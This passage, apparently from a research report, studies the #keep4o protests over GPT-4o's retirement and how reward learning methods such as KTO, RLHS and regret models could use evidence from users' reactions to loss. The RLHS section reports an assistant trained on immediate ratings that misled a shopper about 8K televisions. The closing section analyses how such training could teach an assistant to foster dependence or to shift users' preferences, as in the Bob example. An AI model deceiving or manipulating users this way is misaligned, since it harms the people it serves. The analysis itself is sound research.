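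How people express a loss may also depend on their language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to the greater weight Japanese culture puts on relationships. But the two groups may also differ in age or in what they use ChatGPT for, and 150 posts are too few to separate these explanations. A system that counted expressions of grief would estimate that GPT-4o mattered twice as much to Japanese users, although they may only have been more willing to write about their grief. So the constant k that links value to reaction may differ between populations as well as between individuals.

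### Five things users may have minded

Someone who posted #keep4o could have been objecting to at least five things, and each should respond to a different remedy.

| Possible complaint | What should relieve it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o did a job that GPT-5 did badly | A newer model that does the job well |
| The user had lost a companion | Only GPT-4o itself |
| OpenAI had taken away a choice | The option to select GPT-4o, even for people who then seldom use it |
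| There was no warning | Time to prepare |
| GPT-5 was faulty | Repairs to GPT-5 |

Within a week in August, OpenAI fixed GPT-5, restored GPT-4o, and let users choose between models again, so the later drop in protest posts can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

GPT-5 started badly. ChatGPT had a switch that sent each question to either a faster or a more careful version of the model. Willison quotes Altman explaining that this switch broke on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that the faster version was not much of an advance even when everything worked.

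By February 2026 these faults were long past and users had two weeks' notice, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. A broken launch or a lack of warning therefore cannot explain the second wave. Notice may still soften a loss. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning that an AI interaction was about to end reduced people's sense of loss, particularly if they were strongly attached. But two weeks also gave protesters time to organise, and their success in August gave them reason to think protest would work.

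That success may have affected their grief as well. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how people discuss the end of a chatbot relationship, found that users who thought the loss was reversible kept trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final were more likely to look back and accept it. Similarly, the patients with reversible ostomies did not become happier while they waited.

People had grieved over chatbots before GPT-4o was removed. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Users could still talk to their companions, but many experienced the change as a death, according to research that Lai describes. Jaime Banks found that when another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned because they believed it could not exist outside the app. Many #keep4o posts resemble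 the second reaction. One user, whose assistant was called Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Researchers have also found the language of mourning in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, which *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o had an empathy that its successors lacked. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations on topics such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

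| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in crisis recognition and caution with advice were. In one script, a 17-year-old talks about self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. If the scores are right, protesters wanted back a model that was more cautious with advice but worse at noticing when someone was in danger.

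This doesn't show that users imagined the change. The empathy scores were all near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The AI judge is a product of Michael Keeman's company, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, the model most users complained about. A script can't reproduce the history a person had built up with GPT-4o over a year. Some users may have used "empathy" to mean a chatty tone or a fondness for emojis, which a clinical scale would hardly measure. OpenAI said it restored the model because some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move creative work to a new one.

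Users' impressions aren't a reliable measure either. In the Reddit community, about 22% of the discussions about models mentioned personality changes within a single version. Some of those changes may have been imagined, but others may have been real, because OpenAI did adjust ChatGPT between releases. In September 2025, for example, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

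### Reactance

Some of the anger was about who had made the decision. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. According to the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to win that freedom back when somebody threatens it. They may want the forbidden option more, look for a way round the rule, or attack whoever imposed it. Open pressure tends to provoke more resistance than the same limit arising by accident. A ChatGPT subscriber who rarely used GPT-4o could therefore join the protest because she resented OpenAI choosing for her.

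Suppose Ruth rates how bad it is to lose her assistant's memory. She gives it 5 out of 10 when a server fault causes the loss, and 8 when the company announces that she no longer needs the feature. She loses the same feature for the same length of time in both cases, so the extra 3 points come from how she lost it. They may well be evidence that she values having a say. But a system that learned her values by attributing all 8 points to the memory would overestimate what the memory is worth to her.

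Lai tested whether the loss of choice turned private grievances into public demands. A program searched the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "can't choose", and for words about rights, such as "consent". Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Language about grief or attachment appeared in 19.3% and 13.4% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this evidence, people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to claim rights but not clearly more likely to grieve, which is roughly what reactance would predict.

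The evidence is weak, though. The strongest result comes from only 31 posts with words like "forced" or "dictated", 16 of which (51.6%) used rights language. Without those posts, the difference almost disappears. Among the 41 posts that said more plainly that users couldn't choose, the share was 14.6%, no higher than in the rest. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so a few angry people could have produced the result.

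Another problem with the method is that its list of rights words included "choice", which people complaining about a lost choice are likely to use anyway. The search also missed about nine in ten of the posts that human readers had marked as mentioning lost choice, and these ended up in the comparison group. The data are compatible with people who mentioned lost choice expressing anywhere from slightly less grief than others to more than twice as much.

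The later fall in usage to 0.1% is also consistent with reactance, because people who want the freedom to choose GPT-4o don't have to use it once they have that freedom. But the fall is equally consistent with people having come to prefer the newer models or never bothering to change the default.

### From the number of posts to the size of a loss

Even without reactance, a company couldn't work out from the volume of protest how much GPT-4o was worth to each user. The number of posts is the number of people affected, multiplied by the share of them who post and by how often each of those posts. None of these is the value of what they lost. Two invented changes show how far apart protest and loss can be:

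| | An old model disappears | Answers get slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Loss to each person | $50 | $0.50 |
| Total loss | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Share who post | 10% | 0.01% |
| Posts from each of them | 6 | 1 |
| Total posts | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The first change produces six times as many posts as the second but a tenth of the loss. Dividing by the number of people affected doesn't fix this mismatch, because the first change still produces 6,000 times as many posts per person but 100 times the loss per person.

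Participation in the real protest was similarly uneven. In Lai's collection, 55% of the accounts posted once, and one account posted 79 times. Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to fewer than one for every 100,000 people who used ChatGPT each week, although Wu left out replies, reposts and other platforms. People who were happy with GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change had no reason to use the hashtag.

People also differ in whether they complain or leave, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit in 1970. A user who can easily move to a competitor may leave without complaining, even though she has also lost something. Lai suggests that #keep4o users complained because they thought their companion couldn't exist anywhere else. If so, the protest overrepresents people who had no substitute. Their losses may well be the largest, which would make them a poor sample for estimating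 the average user's loss.

Protesters also write to persuade. Almost 39% of the replies in Lai's collection were addressed to Altman, who could reverse the decision, so the writers had a reason to sound as upset as possible. They may well have been sincere, but the strength of their words is a poor measure of the strength of their feelings. They rarely put a price on their loss either, since only about 1% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand asked for compensation or similar redress.

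OpenAI had access to better evidence. Free users had to subscribe for $20 a month to get the model back. The company could have compared how many of them subscribed that week with the number in an ordinary week to estimate how many would pay to undo the loss. The estimate would be rough, because a subscription includes other features and some people who missed GPT-4o couldn't afford one.

### What tests before the launch could have shown

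In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI described how it normally tests a new model. It gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the model. Expert testers also talk to the model to judge how it feels to use.

These tests did not prepare OpenAI for the protest. Platformer reports that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with the upgrade to GPT-5. In a post that NE Herald reproduced, Altman said that GPT-5 "performs better in most ways" but admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

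Comparisons could have revealed part of this. GPT-4o's manner wouldn't cancel out of a comparison with GPT-5, because only one of the two answers would have it, whereas the same memory was behind both of Ruth's dinner suggestions. But the comparison wouldn't show how strongly people felt. Suppose 95 users in 100 slightly prefer GPT-5 and the other five would be miserable without GPT-4o. GPT-5 would win 95% of the comparisons, and its lead in the reward model would be the same if those five hardly cared. A short trial would also miss whatever depends on months of conversation.

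The removal revealed a minority with strong feelings, but OpenAI could have found them without removing the model. It could have made GPT-5 the default, left GPT-4o in the menu, and asked people who switched back why they did. Those users would have had less reason for reactance, and their explanations would have been more useful than a count of angry posts.

Protests may also share a bias with ratings, since both may favour whatever makes people feel good. When OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025, it trusted users' favourable reactions over expert testers who had said the model felt slightly off. Some of the people who later protested GPT-4o's removal valued the way it comforted and validated them. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, so it may have counted as progress some of what protesters experienced as loss. If ratings and protests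 do share this bias, combining them won't correct it, and training on the protests could reward a model for making people attached to it.

OpenAI seems to have made the most use of the reasons people gave. It says their feedback led to improvements to personality and creative work in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In May 2026, it also gave users longer notice of model retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

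The complaints have not stopped. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, the model's fans said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Each new model may be worse in some way that matters to some people, but people would make the same complaints if they simply preferred whichever model they already had, as Knetsch's students did with their mugs and chocolate.

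## Reward models that could use evidence from loss

Users may complain about a new model because it is worse than the old one, or because it isn't the one they had. To tell which, a learner needs assumptions about how people's values produce their reactions. Machine learning researchers already make such assumptions about comparisons, corrections and other feedback, and could extend those assumptions to reactions to loss.

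### Reactions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to do this. They treat what a person does as a choice, even if nobody listed her options and she wasn't trying to tell the AI system anything. The learner has to work out which options she had and what each would have led to. It then assumes that she tends to pick the option with the better result:

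P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′))

Here c is the option she picked, r(c) is the reward from what it leads to, and the sum covers all her options. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If β is 0, she picks at random. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model that RLHF uses for comparisons.

One example is a person who switches off a robot. She could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that she prefers it to stay where it is. People also reveal preferences without meaning to. If a carpet lies along a route across a room but is spotless, a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it and that the robot should too.

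Ruth's behaviour during the trial week fits the same pattern. Turning the memory back on shows that she prefers having it to going without it, but not by how much, because it took only one click. But if pasting in her notes takes her a minute per chat, having those facts in the conversation must be worth at least about a minute of her time.

Even ordinary ratings could contain loss evidence. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so they interpret a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. Suppose Ruth's lentil curry recipe scores 4.2 when the assistant remembers her nut allergy and 1.2 when it doesn't. On the first day without the memory, she still expects 4.2, so with β = 1 she gives a thumbs-down with probability 1 / (1 + e^−3), or 95%. A month later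 she expects only 1.2, and the probability is 50%. A company could therefore learn something about the memory's value from thumbs-down ratings it collects just after an outage, but not after users have lowered their expectations.

The method works badly if the learner is wrong about the options. A user who posted #keep4o could have kept quiet or moved to a competitor instead. Suppose she values the effort of writing a post at $1 and thinks it raises the chance of getting GPT-4o back by 1 in 100. Posting then makes sense if the model is worth more than $100 to her, or more than $10 if she thinks the post raises the chance by 1 in 10. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 gave people more reason for hope, so the same post in 2026 could be evidence of a smaller loss. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of people may end up with a worse reward function than a designer would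 have written by hand.

### An offer to give something up

The clearest case is an offer of money for going without something. Let v be what a week of the memory is worth to Ruth in dollars, and let m be the offer. She can keep the memory and get v, or accept the offer and get m:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(m − v)))

The surveys about the price of a month without AI used a similar curve, but fitted it to the logarithm of the price and to a whole population, whereas this one describes a single person. Suppose a learner thinks the memory is equally likely to be worth $10 or $30 to Ruth, and that β is 0.2 per dollar. Ruth turns down $20 for it. She would refuse 12% of the time if the memory were worth $10 to her and 88% of the time if it were worth $30. After one refusal, the learner should be 88% confident that it is worth $30.

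That calculation assumes that she treats giving up the memory like any other cost. If she weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, the formula becomes:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(m − λv)))

The value v now appears only in the product λv. If Ruth accepts half the time at $20, then λv = 20, but the memory could be worth $10 to her with λ = 2 or $20 with λ = 1. In both cases, she would accept $10 with probability 12%, $20 with probability 50% and $30 with probability 88%. More offers would help the company estimate her asking price more precisely, but they wouldn't help it tell the two cases apart.

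Comparisons have a similar weakness. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater's choice as depending on how much better one answer is, multiplied by how much attention she gives to the difference. If raters split almost evenly, the two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that most raters missed. The comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases. Xing also gives a three-item example in which the majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model ranks the second-best item first because raters gave some pairs much more attention than others.

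This puts into mathematical form the claim that people overlook what they always have. If Ruth hardly notices that an answer avoids nuts, her choices will barely favour it, however much avoiding nuts matters. Xing shows that the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1 / attention², so doubling a rater's attention cuts the number to a quarter. A week without the memory might double Ruth's attention, though Xing didn't test removal. A "contains cashews" warning beside the answer might work just as well.

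### What other prices would add

A learner could try to separate v from λ by also asking Ruth the most she would pay to get the memory when she doesn't have it. Suppose she says $10, while her asking price is $20. What the $10 implies depends on whether she sees the memory as a gain or as the end of a loss, and on whether spending money feels like a loss.

| How Ruth sees the purchase | Equation for the buying price | Value of the memory | λ |
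|---|---|---|---|
| The memory is a gain and the payment is a loss | $10 = v/λ | $14.14 | 1.41 |
| The memory is a gain and the payment is an ordinary cost | $10 = v | $10 | 2 |
| The memory's return ends a loss and the payment is a loss | $10 = v | $10 | 2 |
| The memory's return ends a loss and the payment is an ordinary cost | $10 = λv | Impossible, since λv = $20 | None |

In the first row, multiplying the two prices cancels λ, so v is the square root of 20 × 10. The third row would apply if the company had just switched the memory off and Ruth still thought of it as hers. She would then weigh both the missing memory and the money by λ, which cancels again. Under the assumptions in the last row, she would have named $20 both times, and the second price would have added no information.

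All four rows also assume that only loss aversion causes the gap between Ruth's prices and that the memory's value to her doesn't change between the two questions. Neither assumption is safe. Chapman and colleagues measured both loss aversion and the gap in 4,000 Americans and found that loss aversion hardly predicted the gap. If Ruth is instead unsure what the memory is worth and answers cautiously, $10 and $20 are the lower and upper ends of her estimate, and $14.14 is a point between them rather than a value with the bias removed.

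The learner could also measure her asking price again after she has gone without the memory, as the Facebook trial did. Suppose it falls from $20 to $17. If λ stayed the same, whatever its level, the memory's value to her fell by 15%, but the two prices don't show what that value was. The fall could also mean that she values the memory as much as before but is less attached to it, with λ down from 2 to 1.7.

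Once she no longer thinks of the memory as hers, it would be more useful to ask whether she would rather have it back for a week or receive $15. She would then be comparing two gains, like the choosers in the mug experiments, so λ drops out. With β = 0.2, she would choose the memory 27% of the time if it were worth $10 to her and 73% of the time if it were worth $20. One choice of the memory raises the learner's confidence in the higher value from 50% to 73%, and three independent choices of it would raise that confidence to 95%. This works only if she has stopped regarding the memory as hers and the break hasn't changed how useful it is. A habit that has faded, or a notebook that now does the same job, would make her less likely to choose the memory without showing that the earlier value was wrong.

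### Guessing values and biases together

The trouble with λ is a special case of a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, where:

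p(R) = π

For any reward function at all, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ruth turns down every offer below $20 and accepts every offer above it. These four explanations fit equally well:

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A memory worth $20 to her | She picks what is best for her |
| A memory worth $10 to her | She counts losses double |
| Nothing in particular | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
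| The opposite of the first row | She always picks what is worst for her |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The third explanation is about as short as possible, since it needs little more than a list of what she does. The fourth adds two minus signs to the first. A realistic account of a person has to be longer, because it must include how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and ask why it seems to be stronger for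 chocolate than for wine.

People nevertheless understand one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what others probably want and which mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an AI system would need some of them too, because it can't derive them from observations alone. Ruth's explanation would help the system only if it already assumed that people's explanations are worth trusting.

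This also affects the dispute over whether loss aversion is a mistake. Suppose laboratory tests established that Ruth's λ is 2. A learner could put the 2 in her planner, as a bias to correct, and value the memory at $10. Or it could put the 2 in her reward function, on the view that she really is worse off when she loses something than when she never had it. Both models predict the same behaviour, so somebody has to choose between them on ethical grounds. It would be better for the developers to do so openly than to leave it to a default setting.

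The result is less discouraging in practice, because a developer rarely needs an exact value and can rule out absurd explanations. If λ is somewhere between 0.8 and 2.5, an asking price of $20 means the memory is worth between $8 and $25 a week to Ruth. If the memory costs $3 a week to run, the company should keep it for any λ in that range. If it costs $12, the decision depends on λ, and the company has reason to ask her more questions.

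### Borrowing the shape of loss aversion

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a training method that takes its form directly from prospect theory. The method trains a language model on outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. It doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question, so a developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

For a prompt x and an output y, the method first calculates how much more likely the model in training is to write y than the model it started from:

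r = ln(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x))

It then compares r with a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the new model has moved from the old one overall. With σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), the value of the output is:

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if people labelled it desirable

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if people labelled it undesirable

The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the average of λ_D − v over desirable outputs and λ_U − v over undesirable ones. (In machine learning, "loss" just means a penalty for error.)

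Suppose a recipe is 100 tokens long, where tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. If the new model is about 13% more likely to produce each token, r is about 12. With z₀ = 2 and β = 0.1, σ(1) = 0.73. The penalty is 0.27 if Ruth gave the recipe a thumbs-up and 0.73 if she gave it a thumbs-down. Training makes the recipe more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. The push is equally strong in both because it depends on how steep the curve is at that point, not on the size of the penalty. The curve flattens as r moves away from z₀ in either direction, so outputs with r far from z₀ have little effect on training. Setting λ_U to 2 would double both the thumbs-down penalty, to 1.46, and the push.

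Despite the name, KTO isn't loss averse by default, because λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues adjust them mainly to correct for uneven data. If there are ten undesirable outputs for every desirable one, they give each desirable output at least ten times the weight. They also tried counting undesirable outputs double with balanced data, which is the setting closest to λ = 2. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 53.5 to 47.0, although its programming score rose slightly. These results are about training language models and aren't evidence of how much people mind losing things.

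In these 2024 experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO is mainly useful for data that come as single approvals and disapprovals, especially when there are many more of one than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the data are comparisons with little noise. The open-source training library TRL added a version of KTO in 2024, so developers can try it without writing their own.

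KTO does not use evidence from loss, however, because nobody in its data loses anything. A person who gives a bad answer a thumbs-down may never have had a better one, and KTO treats her label as a loss only because its formula has a branch for losses. Its reference point, z₀, also describes the language model rather than the user. If the company switched off Ruth's memory feature, her own reference point would still be an assistant that remembers, but z₀ would not change. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a value function fitted to bets with money almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

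They do point out, on theoretical grounds, that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all predicted comparisons unchanged but changes how much value people get from those answers under prospect theory, which weighs losses more heavily than gains. A model can therefore fit people's comparisons perfectly without maximising what the answers are worth to them.

### Rating an answer after seeing what happened

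*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, comes closer because its raters learn the consequences of an answer before judging it. In ordinary RLHF, a person who rates advice straight away has to guess how well it will turn out.

Liang and colleagues call this guess the foresight value. It is the benefit a person expects from the advice after talking to the assistant. The assistant can raise it by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic. The hindsight value is the benefit she should get according to a separate simulation of what happens next. That simulation may contain errors, but it doesn't use the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve its score by exaggerating.

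For example, Ruth asks whether a curry paste is safe for her son. The assistant wrongly says yes, and she gives the answer five stars. If a simulation had first shown her reading "cashews" on the jar, she would have given it one star.

The main test was set in an online shop. An assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer could see none of the features and had to ask the assistant. The customer scored 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product without the feature she needed. If she bought a suitable product, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

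The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and used 10,000 of them for training. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged the service, so the training used no human feedback. When Llama judged the assistant immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while customers' real benefit fell below zero. In one case, the trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three options had 8K resolution, when none did. When Llama saw the outcome before judging, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The pattern was similar for advice on restaurants and online courses.

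The researchers then tested the finished assistants on 200 people, half with each version.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choice to return the product | 64% | 23% |

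People were about equally satisfied with both assistants before they learned the outcome, so their ratings at that point would not have shown which one was misleading them. The published version of *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) reports the same main findings.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence about everyday use. The researchers told participants which feature they needed, used prewritten replies, and built a task in which the assistant had all the information and customers had no way to check it. Customers who can read reviews would be harder to mislead.

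The participants' disappointment also differs from a reaction to losing something they had, because a person who learns that her new television isn't 8K has only lost an expectation. The study's closest evidence from loss is the choice to keep or return the product, since a refund offers money for giving something up. The researchers used this choice to evaluate the assistants, not to train them. Training on it would have raised the problem of λ again. With λ = 2, the owner of an $800 television returns it only if it is worth less than $400 to her, so a low return rate wouldn't prove that most buyers had been well advised.

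A developer could extend the method to removal by simulating a week without the assistant's memory, showing it to Ruth and asking for her verdict. This would spare her son the risk of a real trial. But the simulation's errors would matter more. The simulator in the shop only had to look up whether the television was 8K, while this one would have to predict how often Ruth would miss the memory and how soon she would start keeping a notebook. People are bad at predicting such things about themselves, and a language model that learned from their writing may well make the same mistakes.

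### Regret that nobody feels

Another proposal, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), uses "regret" as a technical term for the difference between what an AI system achieved and the best it could have achieved, rather than for an emotion.

Most reward learning assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues suggest that people also consider where each clip starts and ends. If V* is the most reward that the system could still collect from a given position, then in a setting without chance events:

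regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

They tested this with a delivery van on a grid. In a simple version, the move that reaches the destination earns $50 and every other move costs $1. Suppose the van is 10 moves away, so V* is 50 − 9 = $41. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in the other it drives two squares away. Both clips cost $2, so a model that only adds up rewards predicts that people will have no preference. After the first clip V* is $43, and regret is 41 − (−2 + 43) = 0. After the second V* is $39, and regret is 41 − (−2 + 39) = 4. With the usual S-shaped curve, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

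The researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of the delivery task. The regret model predicted these preferences better than adding up rewards or guessing, with an average penalty of 0.57 compared with 0.62 and 0.69. Its improvement over adding up rewards was modest, equivalent to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57% instead of 54%. The regret model also tended to produce better driving when it had few preferences to learn from.

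Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a learner can always work out which behaviour is best if people compare by regret, but not always if they only add up rewards. For example, changing the $1 cost of each move to a $1 payment adds $2 per move to both clips, so the summed rewards still rank clips of equal length the same way. But a van that earns money by moving should never arrive. Regret does change, because V* depends on the best route.

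This recovers some of the information lost when a constant cancels out, but it wouldn't reveal the value of Ruth's memory feature. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same place, reach the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt usually meet these conditions.

A deeper mismatch is that regret measures how far the system fell short of the best available action, and removing a feature changes which actions are available. Suppose the best dinner suggestion is worth 10 to Ruth when the assistant remembers the allergy. Without the memory, the best it can do is ask about allergies first, which is worth 6. An assistant that asks has a regret of 0, but Ruth has lost 4. To measure her loss, a learner has to compare V* before and after the removal, and the regret model doesn't include that comparison.

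### Changing the question instead of the model

If people don't compare things the way a learner assumes, the developer can change the learner or try to change how people compare. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach with the same delivery task. They wanted to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

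When the researchers showed people each clip's total reward or its regret, with about 40 participants per version, people's preferences clearly shifted towards whichever number they saw. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also shifted their preferences towards it, with 10 people per group. When other participants had to apply the same training to a new game with spaceships, only those who had learned to add up rewards changed how they answered. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

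Changing only the question had smaller effects. People shifted significantly towards adding up rewards when asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path they preferred. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the task that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one way of comparing paths significantly encouraged another. These results are tentative because each group had only nine or ten people.

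They still suggest a cheap experiment with evidence from loss. A company could ask some users how much they would accept to give up the memory, and ask others whether they would rather have the memory or $15 for the coming week. Both questions involve the same outcomes, but the second might lead owners to answer more like choosers. The new wording might also fail, because Ruth knows that she already has the memory. If the answers did differ, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would apply again, because the company couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the new wording had removed a bias or hidden something that people care about.

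### Cancellations and combined evidence

None of KTO, RLHS and the regret model trains on people's reactions to an actual removal. The approach of Jeon and colleagues could, and it could also use companies' existing records of whether customers cancel.

If Ruth renews her assistant subscription at $20 a month, this suggests that it is worth at least $20 to her compared with using the next best assistant, not compared with having none. If she has two similar assistants, she may cancel one to save a few dollars, although she would badly miss having neither. She may also renew without making a choice, because she forgot about the payment.

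Cancellations would be better evidence about a single feature if the company removed it from a random group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 subscribers without the memory cancel in a month, compared with 400 of 10,000 who still have it. Losing the memory then caused about 1% of subscribers to cancel. The result doesn't show how much the others lost, because someone who valued her subscription at $100 could lose $70 of that value and still renew.

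Jeon and colleagues' method can combine such evidence with prices and ratings. The learner calculates the probability of each observation given a set of values, then multiplies these probabilities. A renewal, a refused offer and a page of pasted notes would each narrow down what the memory could be worth. Multiplying is valid only if the errors in these observations are independent. If Ruth asks for $20 because that is what her subscription costs, and later offers $20 to get the memory back for the same reason, the learner will treat the two figures as separate evidence of the memory's value, even though both come from the subscription price.

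Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence of what she values. A user who pays $20 to get an old model back, when she could have complained for free, shows more about how much she values it than a user who only posts a complaint.

A learner can also choose what to ask next. In their experiments with simulated tasks, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better for refining what the system had learned. They note that the system could weigh the information it expects from each kind of feedback against the burden on people. For the memory feature, the company could start by showing Ruth two answers to the same question, one of which ignores the allergy. If her choice didn't settle the decision, the company could ask her for prices. It would have a reason to switch the memory off only if the result could still change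 what the company does, and if it could make the week safe for her son.

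## Incentives, fairness and consent when loss becomes a training signal

A company can study Ruth's reaction to losing the memory feature when deciding whether to keep it, or it can turn reactions like hers into a reward for training the assistant. If it trains on them, the assistant's behaviour affects its score, and training may strengthen whatever makes Ruth miss it, whether or not that benefits her.

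### How an assistant could learn to be missed

Let H be how well off Ruth is with the assistant, L how well off she is after losing it, and N how well off she would be if she had never had it. Then:

H − L = (H − N) + (N − L)

The left side is what she loses. The first bracket is the benefit she gets from the assistant. The second is her dependence on it, meaning how much worse off the loss leaves her than if she had never used it, perhaps because she has stopped keeping her own notes.

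| What the assistant does (invented scores, N = 6) | H | L | Loss, H − L | Benefit, H − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Plans better meals | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Discourages Ruth from keeping notes | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Helps her put an allergy list on the fridge | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

A system rewarded for H − L scores highest by discouraging notes, which does nothing for Ruth, and lowest by helping with the list, which makes her safer. Training could produce this behaviour without any planning by the model:

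1. The company switches the assistant off for a random sample of users and scores how strongly each one reacts.
2. In earlier chats, the assistant happened to tell some of them not to bother writing things down.
3. Those users have no notes, so they react more strongly.
4. Training makes the replies that came before strong reactions more likely.
5. In the next round, more users have no notes, and replies that discourage notes more firmly score higher still.

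This is a prediction, since none of the experiments described below trained a model on reactions to loss. But there is a mathematical reason to expect it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems that can change the preferences people judge them by. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After n of them, the total is:

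−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

If doing nothing scores 0, the total score for converting Bob is 0 after two steps and positive from the third. A system that maximises its total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

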